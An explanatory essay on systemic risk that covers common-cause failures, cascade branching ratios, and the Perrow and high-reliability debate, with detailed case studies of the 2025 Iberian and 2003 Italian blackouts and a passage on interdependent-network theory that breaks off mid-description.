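# Systemic risk in interconnected technological and economic systems: how reliable components can fail together

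## Why reliable parts do not make a reliable whole

Systemic risk is the risk that a large part of a system fails together because its parts are linked or share a cause of failure. Power grids, banking systems, supply chains and software services used by thousands of firms all carry this risk. Most of the parts are very reliable, and a transmission line or a bank can go for years without trouble. Engineers and regulators have spent decades making each one safer. The whole system still fails occasionally, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 or the Iberian blackout of 2025, and inspecting the parts one at a time gives little warning of such failures.

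Improving safety part by part has worked well against ordinary risks. Fatal accidents at work in Germany fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018), in *Systemic Risks*, contrast this with the poorer record on risks that spread through networks. They start from Kaufman and Scott's 2003 definition of systemic risk as the breakdown of an entire system, as opposed to its individual parts, evident when most of the parts move together. They restrict the term to systems that supply something people urgently need, since a car that breaks down has also failed as a whole, but explaining it requires no special theory.

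In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), the physicist Dirk Helbing defines systemic risk as the risk of failures that depend on one another and cascade through a network. Writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Poledna, Rovenskaya and colleagues also include shocks that hit many institutions at the same time. The wider definition is better because it covers two mechanisms that look alike from outside but need different remedies. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once without any of them causing another to fail, as when a flood disables three pumps. In a cascade, each failure makes further failures more likely. For example, when a power line disconnects, its load shifts to other lines and can overload one of them.

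### Shared causes

Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps, any one of which is enough, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a bad batch of lubricant. The probability of losing all three is then about 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The plant is about 500 times more likely to lose its cooling than if the failures were independent, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

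A fourth pump would make it a hundred times less likely that all the pumps fail independently, but the chance that a shared cause disables them would stay at 1 in 2,000. Engineers call this the beta-factor model. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software vendor's help page, states its central assumption that every part in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Real shared causes often spare some parts, so the model tends to overestimate the risk for large groups.

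*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in pairs of motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants, 1.07% of failure events disable both pumps. Each such event counts against both pumps, so shared failures make up about 2% of either pump's own failures, and the 5% above is high for this equipment. Even at that rate, two pumps that each fail on 1% of demands would fail together about once in 3,200 demands, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. The share of events that disable both pumps also depends on the cause. It is 3.47% for failures that come from the surroundings (heat, debris, fire) and 1.52% for design faults.

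Similar parts are more likely to fail from a shared cause. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment among the similarities to check for. This is a problem for anyone buying redundancy, meaning spare parts or alternative routes that take over when one fails, because the cheapest spare is usually a second copy of the same thing. Helbing advises building the backup on different principles from the original. Failures from shared causes can become less common. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year at US reactors in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. They do not explain the fall, and they treat it partly as a nuisance, because so few events remain that the fraction of failures with a shared cause is getting hard to estimate.

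Power line failures are much less independent than the pump failures. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) examined 14 years of records from a North American grid with 614 lines. A second line went out together with the first in 8.4% of cases, compared with at most 0.2% if the lines had failed independently. More than half of these double outages involved two lines that met at a substation, compared with 2% if the pairs had been random. The researchers suspect the cause is breaker arrangements that disconnect two lines for a single fault, but they had no substation designs to check this.

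### Cascades and the branching ratio

The simplest mathematics of cascades comes from the study of family trees. Each failure is a parent, and the failures it directly causes are its children. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) measures how strongly outages spread using the branching ratio, R, which is the average number of children per parent.

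Suppose each failure causes an average of R further failures, which cause R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the cascade always dies out, and the average total number of failures is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R). When R is above 1, a cascade may still die out by chance, but often it grows until no parts are left to fail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes cascades as either very small or very large when R is above 1, and as following a power law when R is exactly 1, which means that their frequency falls only slowly as their size grows.

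The average understates how bad things get as R approaches 1. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, give a formula for the size up to which the power law holds before large cascades become exponentially rare. It is 1/(R − 1 − ln R), and it grows much faster than the mean:

| Branching ratio R | Average failures per initial failure | Size beyond which cascades become exponentially rare |
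|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 |

An operator who watches averages would see them worsen tenfold between the last two rows, while the reach of the worst cascades grows about a hundredfold.

Real grids are mostly far below this level. Dobson and colleagues grouped the 10,942 automatic outages in the 14-year record into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which ended at the first stage. The branching ratio was 0.28, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. It was 0.36 at peak hours, and 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather, compared with 0.13 in the rest. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) uses a newer measure that covers only the first moments, when automatic protection acts. In its fits to data from two US grids, outage patterns with two lines are about 17 or 18 times rarer than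 those with one.

The weather figure needs care because it can mix the two mechanisms. The method counts any outage within an hour of the last one as part of the same cascade, without establishing what caused it. Storms raised the average line's outage rate from 1.1 to 8.1 a year. If wind knocks down six lines within an hour, the method counts a cascade, even though this is a common-cause failure. The authors say they cannot tell how much of the 0.55 comes from spreading and how much from weather. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since stronger towers help against wind and spare capacity helps against spreading.

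R can exceed its 14-year average of 0.28 on a bad afternoon because it depends on the state of the system and rises with load. Dobson and colleagues explain in a 2007 overview that when a line fails in a heavily loaded system, it shifts more power onto the other lines, which have less spare capacity to take it. In all the blackout records they collect, from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, blackout frequency falls with size roughly as a power law. Huge blackouts are rare in these records, but they are costly enough that their share of the total risk rivals that of small ones. A standard analysis that assumes independent failures would treat them as too rare to worry about.

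### What better parts do and do not change

The expected number of failures in a year is the number of initial failures multiplied by 1/(1−R), where R is the average number of further failures each failure directly causes and is less than 1. Better parts reduce the number of initial failures, but they do not by themselves lower R, which depends on how one part's failure affects its neighbours.

In a stylised model in the 2007 overview, n identical components start with random loads, and each failure adds a fixed extra load to every other component. The branching ratio is roughly n times that extra load, divided by the difference between the heaviest and lightest initial loads. This estimate does not depend on how often components fail on their own.

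Suppose the owners of a system buy better parts, halve the number of initial failures, and then take the good record as a reason to run with less slack, so that R rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The average number of failures a year stays the same, because there are half as many cascades but each causes twice as many failures on average. By the formula in the 2007 overview, however, cascades of around 1,000 failures become about 28 times as frequent. Most of the time, the owners would see fewer incidents than before and conclude that the system had improved.

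Dobson and colleagues argue that power grids routinely lose their slack. When blackouts are rare, a grid has spare capacity that is profitable to use, and when they are frequent, the grid gets upgrades. In a 2004 conference paper, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated this process, with demand growing slowly and engineers strengthening the lines involved in each blackout. Cutting the rate of random line failures changed little. How close a line could run to its hard limit before it started to fail and attract an upgrade mattered more. Lines that worked right up to the limit were in one sense more reliable, but the largest blackouts were up to five times as frequent with them as with lines that started to fail at 80% of the limit.

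That last step is also the weak point, because the model uses the same number to represent a more reliable line and a line run with a thinner safety margin. Newman and colleagues call the study preliminary. It also contains a clear exception, in which lines less likely to fail once overloaded reduced large blackouts but increased small ones. That fits the argument well enough, since holding up under a neighbour's load is the kind of reliability that lowers R. Doubling every line cut large blackouts by almost 30%, and tripling them brought almost no further reduction. Newman and colleagues warn that even this gain may not last, since operators may be tempted to run two half-loaded parallel lines at full load.

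Some of these researchers go further and argue that grids drive themselves to the critical point, R = 1. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* disputes this based on its own analysis of a North American blackout series, and a measured average of 0.28 seems too low for a system at the critical point. The weaker claim, that good performance tempts people to use up the safety margin that produced it, can be true even if the stronger one is false. It would help explain why large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006 despite all efforts, a finding by Hines and colleagues that *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes. Other explanations would also fit that record, which is now old.

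### Feedback, thresholds and tight coupling

In an amplifying feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause. A threshold is the point at which a small further change in a condition produces a large change in the whole system. The two often occur together, and one of Helbing's simulations shows how.

One model network has 2,500 nodes in a grid, each linked to its four neighbours. At each time step, a failed node infects each neighbour with probability 0.08 and recovers with probability 0.4, provided the system can pay 80 units for the repair. Every healthy node earns one unit per step. While repairs are funded, a failed node stays down for 2.5 steps on average and passes its failure to about 4 × 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.8 others, so failures die out. A few nodes have a fifth link to a distant node, and each of these passes its failure to about one other. The whole network earns enough for about 31 repairs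 per step, which can sustain repairs for roughly 76 failed nodes, or 3% of the total. If more nodes fail, repairs cost more than the healthy nodes earn, and the reserve drains. Once it is empty, no node recovers, every failed node keeps infecting its neighbours, and failure spreads explosively. Adding a few more long links was enough to cause this collapse, with no change to the nodes themselves.

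Helbing's general condition for a runaway cascade is that damage spreads faster than the damaged parts recover, or that interactions outweigh the friction slowing them. His most vivid example is a dense crowd. Above a critical density, accidental pushes are enough to make people fall, because the pushes pass from body to body and add up.

The remaining factor is tight coupling, which means that links are so fast and have so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Even a slow cascade is tightly coupled if the response is slower. On a power grid, automatic protection acts within a minute, while human operators usually need up to an hour, so operators effectively play no part in the first minute of a cascade.

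From all this, Helbing concludes that disasters in man-made systems result mostly from how those systems connect, even when everyone involved is skilled and behaves properly, and that growing size, denser networks, thinner reserves and fast innovation are making the problem worse. His description of the mechanisms is well supported, but his forecast is much less so. His article is an argued perspective that rests on models and analogies, such as the chain reaction in nuclear fission, and he concedes that most scientific understanding covers only sparse, static or otherwise special networks. Extra links also carry help as well as failure, as the doubled power lines did.

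### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a related argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with Three Mile Island as his leading case. In 1979, several faults that were unremarkable on their own combined at that nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed, and the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling.

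Perrow argued that every part fails sometimes, and that in a complex system small failures combine in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, the accident unfolds before anyone understands what is happening. Safety devices help, but each one adds parts and interactions of its own. The organisation also faces conflicting demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled obedience to a central plan. Perrow concluded that such systems will have accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

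In reply, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that should have been failing but were not. They examined aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear utility during the 1980s, and the organisational psychologist Karl Weick developed the theory with them. On a carrier's flight deck they found an answer to Perrow's bind. The chain of command is strict in quiet hours, but when the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows most, and the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt a landing. People watch one another's work, rehearse constantly and take small slips seriously. These habits reduce the number of initial failures and also lower R, because somebody catches the first error before it causes others.

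Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree less than they appear to. Perrow said accidents will happen but gave no rate, so he is not contradicted by the Berkeley group, which showed that the rate can be very low. A long record without accidents cannot refute his theory, and hardly anything else could, which is a real weakness. Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough near-accidents to side mostly with Perrow.

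The high-reliability reply may not extend to interconnected systems. La Porte and his colleagues showed what a single disciplined organisation can do, but not whether a thousand separate ones can do it together. An aircraft carrier has one captain, one purpose and a navy that pays for constant training. A power market or a payment network has many owners, none of whom commands the rest, and each saves money by trimming its own slack.

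### From outage to collapse

"Failure" can mean anything from an evening's power cut to the end of a civilisation, so it helps to distinguish three levels, which differ in severity, extent and duration.

An outage is a loss of function that operators restore, typically within hours or days. It can be very widespread, like the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people across eight American states and two Canadian provinces. A regional disaster is more severe and lasts for weeks or longer. Many people die or lose their livelihoods, but the region can get help from places that still work. A global collapse is a severe and lasting loss of the functions that a society needs, across so much of the world that no intact region is left to send help.

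Real events do not always rank high on all three measures. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 reached most of the world and did harm for years, but supplies of food and electricity continued, so it was far from a collapse. The same caution applies to Helbing's remark, in the ETH Zurich statement *Global networks must be redesigned, professor says* (2013), that the damage from a cascade might in certain cases be "practically unbounded". A branching ratio measures the extent of a cascade, but not how long the broken parts stay broken or who is left to repair them.

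## The Iberian blackout of 2025: protective devices that spread a failure

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and about 55 million people lost power. The day was mild and sunny, and the operators had calculated that the grid could lose any single line or power station and keep running. In the last minute before the collapse, protective equipment began disconnecting power plants from the grid because the voltage was too high. Each disconnection raised the voltage further at the plants still connected.

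### The N-1 rule

Grid operators plan around a rule called N-1, under which a grid of N elements must keep working after the loss of any one of them. Suppose three parallel lines, each with a capacity of 100, carry 60 each. If one disconnects, the other two carry 90 each, and customers notice nothing. If the lines carry 70 each, the same fault puts 105 on each of the other two. Both trip, and all 210 units of supply are lost. The limit is 66.7 per line, because two lines can carry only 200 between them, but on an ordinary day a grid running at 68 per line looks much the same as one running at 66.

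A protective trip is the automatic disconnection of a device to save it from damage. It works well for the line, which would otherwise overheat, but it moves the load onto the neighbours. (Real lines can carry a small overload for some minutes, which gives operators time to reduce the flow.)

A grid that meets the rule can still fail from overload. The grid at 60 per line survives the loss of one line but not two, so after each loss operators have to rearrange the flows before another line fails. They can't always do this in time, because two lines can fail together. The rule also deals only with lines that carry too much power, while part of the trouble in Spain was that lines carried too little.

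### Reactive power

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the physics for non-engineers. A European grid runs on alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second. Coils and capacitors on the grid store a little energy and return it twice in each cycle. Engineers call this flow reactive power. It averages zero and does no useful work, but it affects the voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Sending it a long way would require a large difference in voltage, so each region has to balance its own reactive power.

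A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which stays fairly constant, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, which varies a great deal. If the current falls by half, the line absorbs only a quarter as much. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage and a lightly loaded one raises it, which is why operators often switch some lines off at night.

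Spain relied mainly on conventional power stations and shunt reactors to hold its voltage steady. Conventional stations have spinning generators that can absorb or produce reactive power smoothly as the voltage changes. Shunt reactors are large coils, which Spanish operators switched on and off by hand. Wind and solar plants could have helped, as they do in Portugal and Britain, but Spanish rules required them to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and real power (a fixed "power factor"), whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of real power. When its output drops by 500 MW, it therefore absorbs about 100 MVAr less reactive power and the voltage rises, even if the output fell for purely commercial reasons.

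### The half hour before the collapse

Wind and solar made up about 70% of Spain's generation that day, much of it in the south-west, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. According to Bialek, only ten conventional stations were supporting the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west. A fire had disabled one plant, and another that the operator called on did not connect in time.

Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage across Iberia rose and fell about 0.6 times a second. Investigators traced this oscillation to the electronic controls of a wind or solar plant in southern Spain. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern that European operators know well. Large swings can endanger the grid, so the operators used measures from an agreed protocol. They reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France,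 and disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

These measures damped the oscillations. They also raised the voltage, because the same power now spread over more lines, less of it was leaving the country, and fewer coils were absorbing reactive power. The voltage stayed within its limits at first, so the operators had no clear sign that they were close to another problem.

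### Ninety seconds

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The sequence of events below draws on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The time of the full blackout comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication.

| Time | Event |
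|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The main 400 kV grid is below 420 kV, with no notable oscillation |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller ones lose 208 MW; net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, cutting off 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip, cutting off 928 MW |
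| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

Some of the rise in local demand may have come from rooftop solar panels disconnecting, because the homes beneath them then drew power from the grid.

The blackout cut off all electricity demand in Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW). Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers first use the few that can start unaided to power small islands of the network, and then join the islands together. Several of these attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts full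 restoration of the transmission grid at 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. France and Morocco could supply power across the border because they still had it, and the rest of Europe was hardly affected.

### How disconnections raised the voltage

When a plant that is absorbing reactive power trips, it stops absorbing it and the voltage rises. The lines that carried the plant's real power across the country now carry less current and absorb less reactive power themselves, which raises the voltage further. If the voltage exceeds another plant's limit, that plant trips too, and the process repeats.

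Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the plants behind it were sending out 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. By the estimate above, losing the transformer removed more absorption than the 500 MW decline in the preceding minute had. The protective relay was measuring the transformer's 220 kV side, where the voltage was too high. But the main grid at that point was at 417.9 kV, below even the stricter European limit of 420 kV, so an operator watching it would have seen a normal reading.

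Whether such a loop dies out depends on how many plants are close to tripping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 plants have trip settings spread evenly over a range of 10 kV, and that each trip raises the voltage at the others by 0.05 kV. Each trip then pushes an average of 100 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.5 more plants past their limits, and the cascade fades. If the settings are spread over only 4 kV, this average, called the branching ratio, is 1.25, and the cascade can trip most of the plants. Voltage control that cancelled half of each rise would lower the ratio to about 0.6.

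Spain's rules let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV on occasion, whereas Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the highest voltage the operator could allow was at most 5 kV below the level at which plants could legally disconnect.

Manual control was also too slow. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to switch in the rest. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel found that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds. The extreme overvoltage was too brief to count as a voltage violation under the official European scale for grid incidents, which requires voltage above 110% of its nominal value for more than 30 seconds. In Spain this lasted 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL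 SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls. As a last defence, both countries had equipment that responds by automatically disconnecting some customers, so that demand matches the remaining supply. The equipment worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of power, and this emergency came from high voltage. Disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes motors that were absorbing reactive power. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, notes this risk.

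More inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have prevented the blackout either, though early public discussion often blamed a lack of it. The panel's simulations showed Iberia losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid even with much more inertia.

### Did the parts work?

Much of the equipment and many of the people followed the rules. Wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, as Spanish regulations required, although this was the wrong behaviour for the grid. The operators damped the oscillations, automatic equipment disconnected customers as planned, and the links to France tripped as they should when two grids fall out of step.

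Conventional generators were supposed to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but the panel found that several large ones did not. The rules set no standard for response speed and no financial penalty for missing the target. Some wind and solar plants had overvoltage protection set below the legal limit, or set to act instantly when a short delay would have let the disturbance pass. Digital Substation counted at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements. The cause of some disconnections remains unknown, partly because, as pv magazine reports, several owners said they had no fault records.

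The blackout is not a simple case of reliable parts failing together, because some of the parts were not up to standard. But few of them had broken down. A plant that trips too early is unharmed and can run again once the grid is back, and its owner may never have noticed the faulty setting. Ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, mostly benefits the rest of the grid, while the plant's owner bears the risk of damaged equipment. Electricity users can face the same trade-off between protecting their equipment and staying connected, as data centres in Virginia did when they left the grid during voltage disturbances.

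Full compliance with the rules would have helped, and might have been enough to prevent the blackout. But the rules still allowed Spain to have manually operated reactors, wind and solar plants that did not respond to voltage, and almost no gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The panel concluded that no factor would have caused the collapse on its own.

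### The dispute between the grid operator and the generators

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed the generators. In its account, the first plants to disconnect did so at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and conventional stations did not absorb as much reactive power as required. It had assumed in its daily calculations that every plant would comply. It also said the events had "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", since several large losses came one after another.

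The N-1 rule covers the loss of one element and whatever that loss causes, so that last point depends on whether the Granada trip caused the trips near Badajoz. If it did, then losing a single transformer brought down the grid, and the grid was not N-1 secure at 12:32:57, whatever the calculations had shown. If the Badajoz plants tripped independently, Red Eléctrica is right that the grid lost more than the rule covers. The evidence does not settle which happened. The first Badajoz trip came nineteen seconds after the Granada trip, and the voltage had been rising before the Granada trip. When the first Badajoz line tripped, the main grid there measured 435.4 kV, high enough that an older plant could disconnect legally, although Modern Power Systems reports that the loss itself may have affected the measurement.

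Albustami and Taha point out that the standard real-time check also does not test whether the voltage at a relay inside a power plant will cross its trip setting before the grid settles after losing an element. The check computes only the flows and transmission voltages that the grid would settle at, so a grid can pass it and still be one trip away from a cascade.

The generators' case appears in EPRI's review, which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for. EPRI says it does not assign blame, but most of its observations concern how the grid was run. Before April 2025, repeated overvoltages in Spain had caused plants and customers to disconnect. On the day of the blackout, the schedule included fewer voltage-controlling units than on any other day recorded in 2025. That morning, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage, which EPRI says can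 make the state of the grid harder to track. The review draws on measurements from Iberdrola and on the panel's factual report of October 2025, not on the panel's final findings.

Each side has a good point about the other. Red Eléctrica's reliance on compliance looks weak, because its control room could not see in real time how far the plants were falling short. The generators' complaint about thin voltage support also looks weak, because some of them had agreed to provide that support and did not. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that an official Spanish inquiry also found fault on both sides, blaming errors at conventional plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator.

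Regulators bear some responsibility too. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for approval to change the rules. The company had sent the regulator a draft in July 2021. The panel was careful not to assign liability. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) shows that experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, although Red Eléctrica also had a representative on it.

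### What could have broken the loop

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Most of its recommendations are meant to interrupt the same feedback loop. It recommends that wind and solar plants respond to voltage, that reactors switch automatically, that Spain keep to the European voltage range of 380–420 kV, and that operators check that plants' protection settings match the grid's needs. The technology for these measures already exists, but the recommendations are voluntary.

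Albustami and Taha propose a different security check. For each possible event, such as a trip or a switching action, their method calculates the voltage at every relay over the next few moments and predicts which plants will disconnect. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, and it flagged every event that caused a second trip within the time the relays take to act. To use it, an operator would need to know the relay settings, and some settings in Spain did not comply with the rules. The method can put bounds on missing data, but with poor data it will more often be unable to declare a plant safe.

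### What long records show about blackout sizes

The Iberian collapse was the first blackout in Europe caused by a cascade of overvoltage trips, but large blackouts happen regularly. The power engineer Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, estimates that one or two major ones occur worldwide each year.

In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found that they became rarer only slowly as their size increased, a pattern called a heavy tail. If sizes followed an exponential curve, about one blackout in 22,000 would be at least ten times the average size. In a simple heavy-tailed case, blackouts above a given size become only ten times rarer when that size grows tenfold. Blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW would then cause as much total loss over time as those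 of 100 to 1,000 MW.

The four researchers compared this record with a model sandpile, in which falling grains steepen the pile until it is always on the verge of sliding. The two sets of statistics had the same form, and the researchers concluded that the blackout data seemed consistent with a grid that moves to a critical point on its own. They were right to be cautious, because a heavy tail can arise in other ways.

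One explanation is that a few cities are vastly larger than the rest, and when a blackout cuts off a whole city, the size of the blackout depends on how many people live there. *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) uses a model based on this idea to produce heavy-tailed blackout sizes without requiring the grid to organise itself.

Alternatively, the branching ratio may usually stay near its measured average of 0.28 but come close to 1 on a few bad days. In the standard branching model, where the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that a cascade exceeds 50 failures is far below one in a billion at a ratio of 0.28 and about 4% at 0.9. A grid that spent one day in a hundred at 0.9 and the rest at 0.28 would have nearly all its large cascades on those days, yet its average ratio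 would still look safe. A mix of many stress levels can also produce a long tail. Cascade sizes alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The ratio of 0.28 also doesn't indicate how much danger Spain faced, because it comes from records of transmission line outages. On 28 April the failure spread from plant to plant through changes in voltage, and the links to Morocco and France tripped only after Iberia had begun to fall out of step.

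## The Italian blackout of 2003 and the theory of networks that depend on each other

The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 began when Italy lost its power links to other countries, unlike the Spanish blackout of 2025. The grid of mainland Italy and Sicily collapsed two and a half minutes later, and the last customers waited more than 18 hours for power.

Physicists have since made this blackout their standard example of interdependent networks, which are networks whose parts need parts of another network to work. Power stations, for instance, need a communication network to control them, and that network needs electricity. According to the theory, two such networks can collapse all at once after damage that either would survive alone. The mathematics is sound, but the official inquiry gives little support to the account of the blackout that made the theory famous.

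### How Italy lost its imports

At 3 a.m. Italy was importing about 7,000 MW, a quarter of the power it was using. Electricity was cheaper abroad, so traders filled the cross-border lines even when demand was near its lowest for the week. About 3,500 MW went to pumping water uphill to refill reservoirs. These figures and the sequence of events come from the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

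At 03:01 a heavily loaded Swiss line, the Lukmanier, sagged too close to a tree. Current jumped across the gap and the line tripped. Its load moved to neighbouring lines, and a second Swiss line, the San Bernardino, rose to about 110% of its capacity. It could carry that overload for about 15 minutes before overheating.

Operators spent the first ten minutes trying to reconnect the Lukmanier line. An automatic device blocked the reconnection because the voltages at the two ends were 42 degrees out of phase, above its limit of 30. ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, then phoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to cut imports by 300 MW. GRTN had done so by 03:21, but the cut was too small. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line, now hot and sagging, also flashed over to a tree. About 12 seconds later, all the main links between Italy and the rest of Europe had tripped.

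The remedy on the ETRANS checklist for this fault was to ask Rome to stop the pumps, which would have been sufficient and which GRTN could have done in about five minutes. Because this remedy was available, UCTE judged that the grid had met the N-1 rule before the first line tripped. That is a generous reading of the rule, since the grid was secure only if two control rooms in different countries agreed on the right action by phone within a quarter of an hour. They had no formal agreement about the pumps, only past practice.

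ETRANS maintained that it had told GRTN about the lost line and the overload. GRTN remembered only the request for 300 MW, and neither side produced a recording. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, blamed the Italians for reacting too slowly and argued that UCTE had identified the blackout's trigger but not its cause.

Once cut off, Italy was 6,646 MW short of power, and the grid's frequency fell. Automatic equipment disconnected the pumps and many customers, reducing demand by about 10,900 MW. This would have more than covered the lost imports, but voltage in northern Italy had collapsed as the links failed, and protective devices also disconnected generators exposed to abnormal conditions. That removed another 7,500 MW of supply, and the generators still running could raise their output only a little. The grid was then about 1,900 MW short, the frequency fell below 47.5 Hz, and the remaining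 power stations disconnected automatically to prevent damage.

### Did communication failures spread the blackout?

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues set out the theory in a 2009 preprint, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. The version published in *Nature* in 2010 opened with the Italian blackout. In its account, the shutdown of power stations caused nodes of the internet communication network to fail, which in turn caused more power stations to fail.

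Later work repeats this account, sometimes in stronger terms. La (2017), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems*, writes that the communication failure set off rapid cascading failures through much of the power grid. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by two of the original researchers, adds transport networks to the systems whose failure accelerated the blackout.

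The UCTE inquiry named four root causes, none of them a loss of communications: the failure to reconnect the first line that tripped, the operators' lack of urgency, the instability and voltage collapse as Italy separated from the rest of the grid, and possibly poor tree-cutting. Its table of reasons why large generators tripped includes turbine faults, low frequency and hot exhaust gas, but not lost communications. The equipment that disconnected customers responded to the frequency it measured locally, so it needed no outside messages, and about 85% of its 1,300 relays worked normally.

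*The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004), an engineering account, also attributes the collapse to the loss of synchronism with Europe and a shortage of power. Berizzi faults the automatic disconnection of customers, whereas UCTE says it worked but had too few customers to disconnect at night, when contracts and the law protected most of the remaining load. Neither explanation involves telecommunications. Grid operators wrote the UCTE report about their own industry, which is a reason for caution, but blaming a telecom failure would have been convenient for them.

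At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, trouble in a telecom company's network left the control centre in Rome without data from the Florence area and the area north of Rome. The data did not return until 13:17. From 08:50 the centre also had no data from Naples and Palermo. Crews had to go to important substations in the south and switch equipment by hand. UCTE thought the first loss had little effect on how long it took to restore power, but that the second complicated the work in central and southern Italy. UCTE does not explain why the telecom network failed. The three-hour delay would fit backup batteries running down, but that is a guess.

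The two networks did depend on each other, but the effect took hours to appear and slowed the repair. The cascade was over by 03:28, and nothing in the inquiry indicates that a failed communication network contributed to it. The theory therefore has to be judged without using the blackout as evidence for it.

### The model step by step

Buldyrev and colleagues imagine two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. The nodes of A could be power stations and those of B communication nodes. Within each network, links join nodes at random, and each node has k links on average (its average "degree"). Every node in A also has one partner in B, and each partner needs the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

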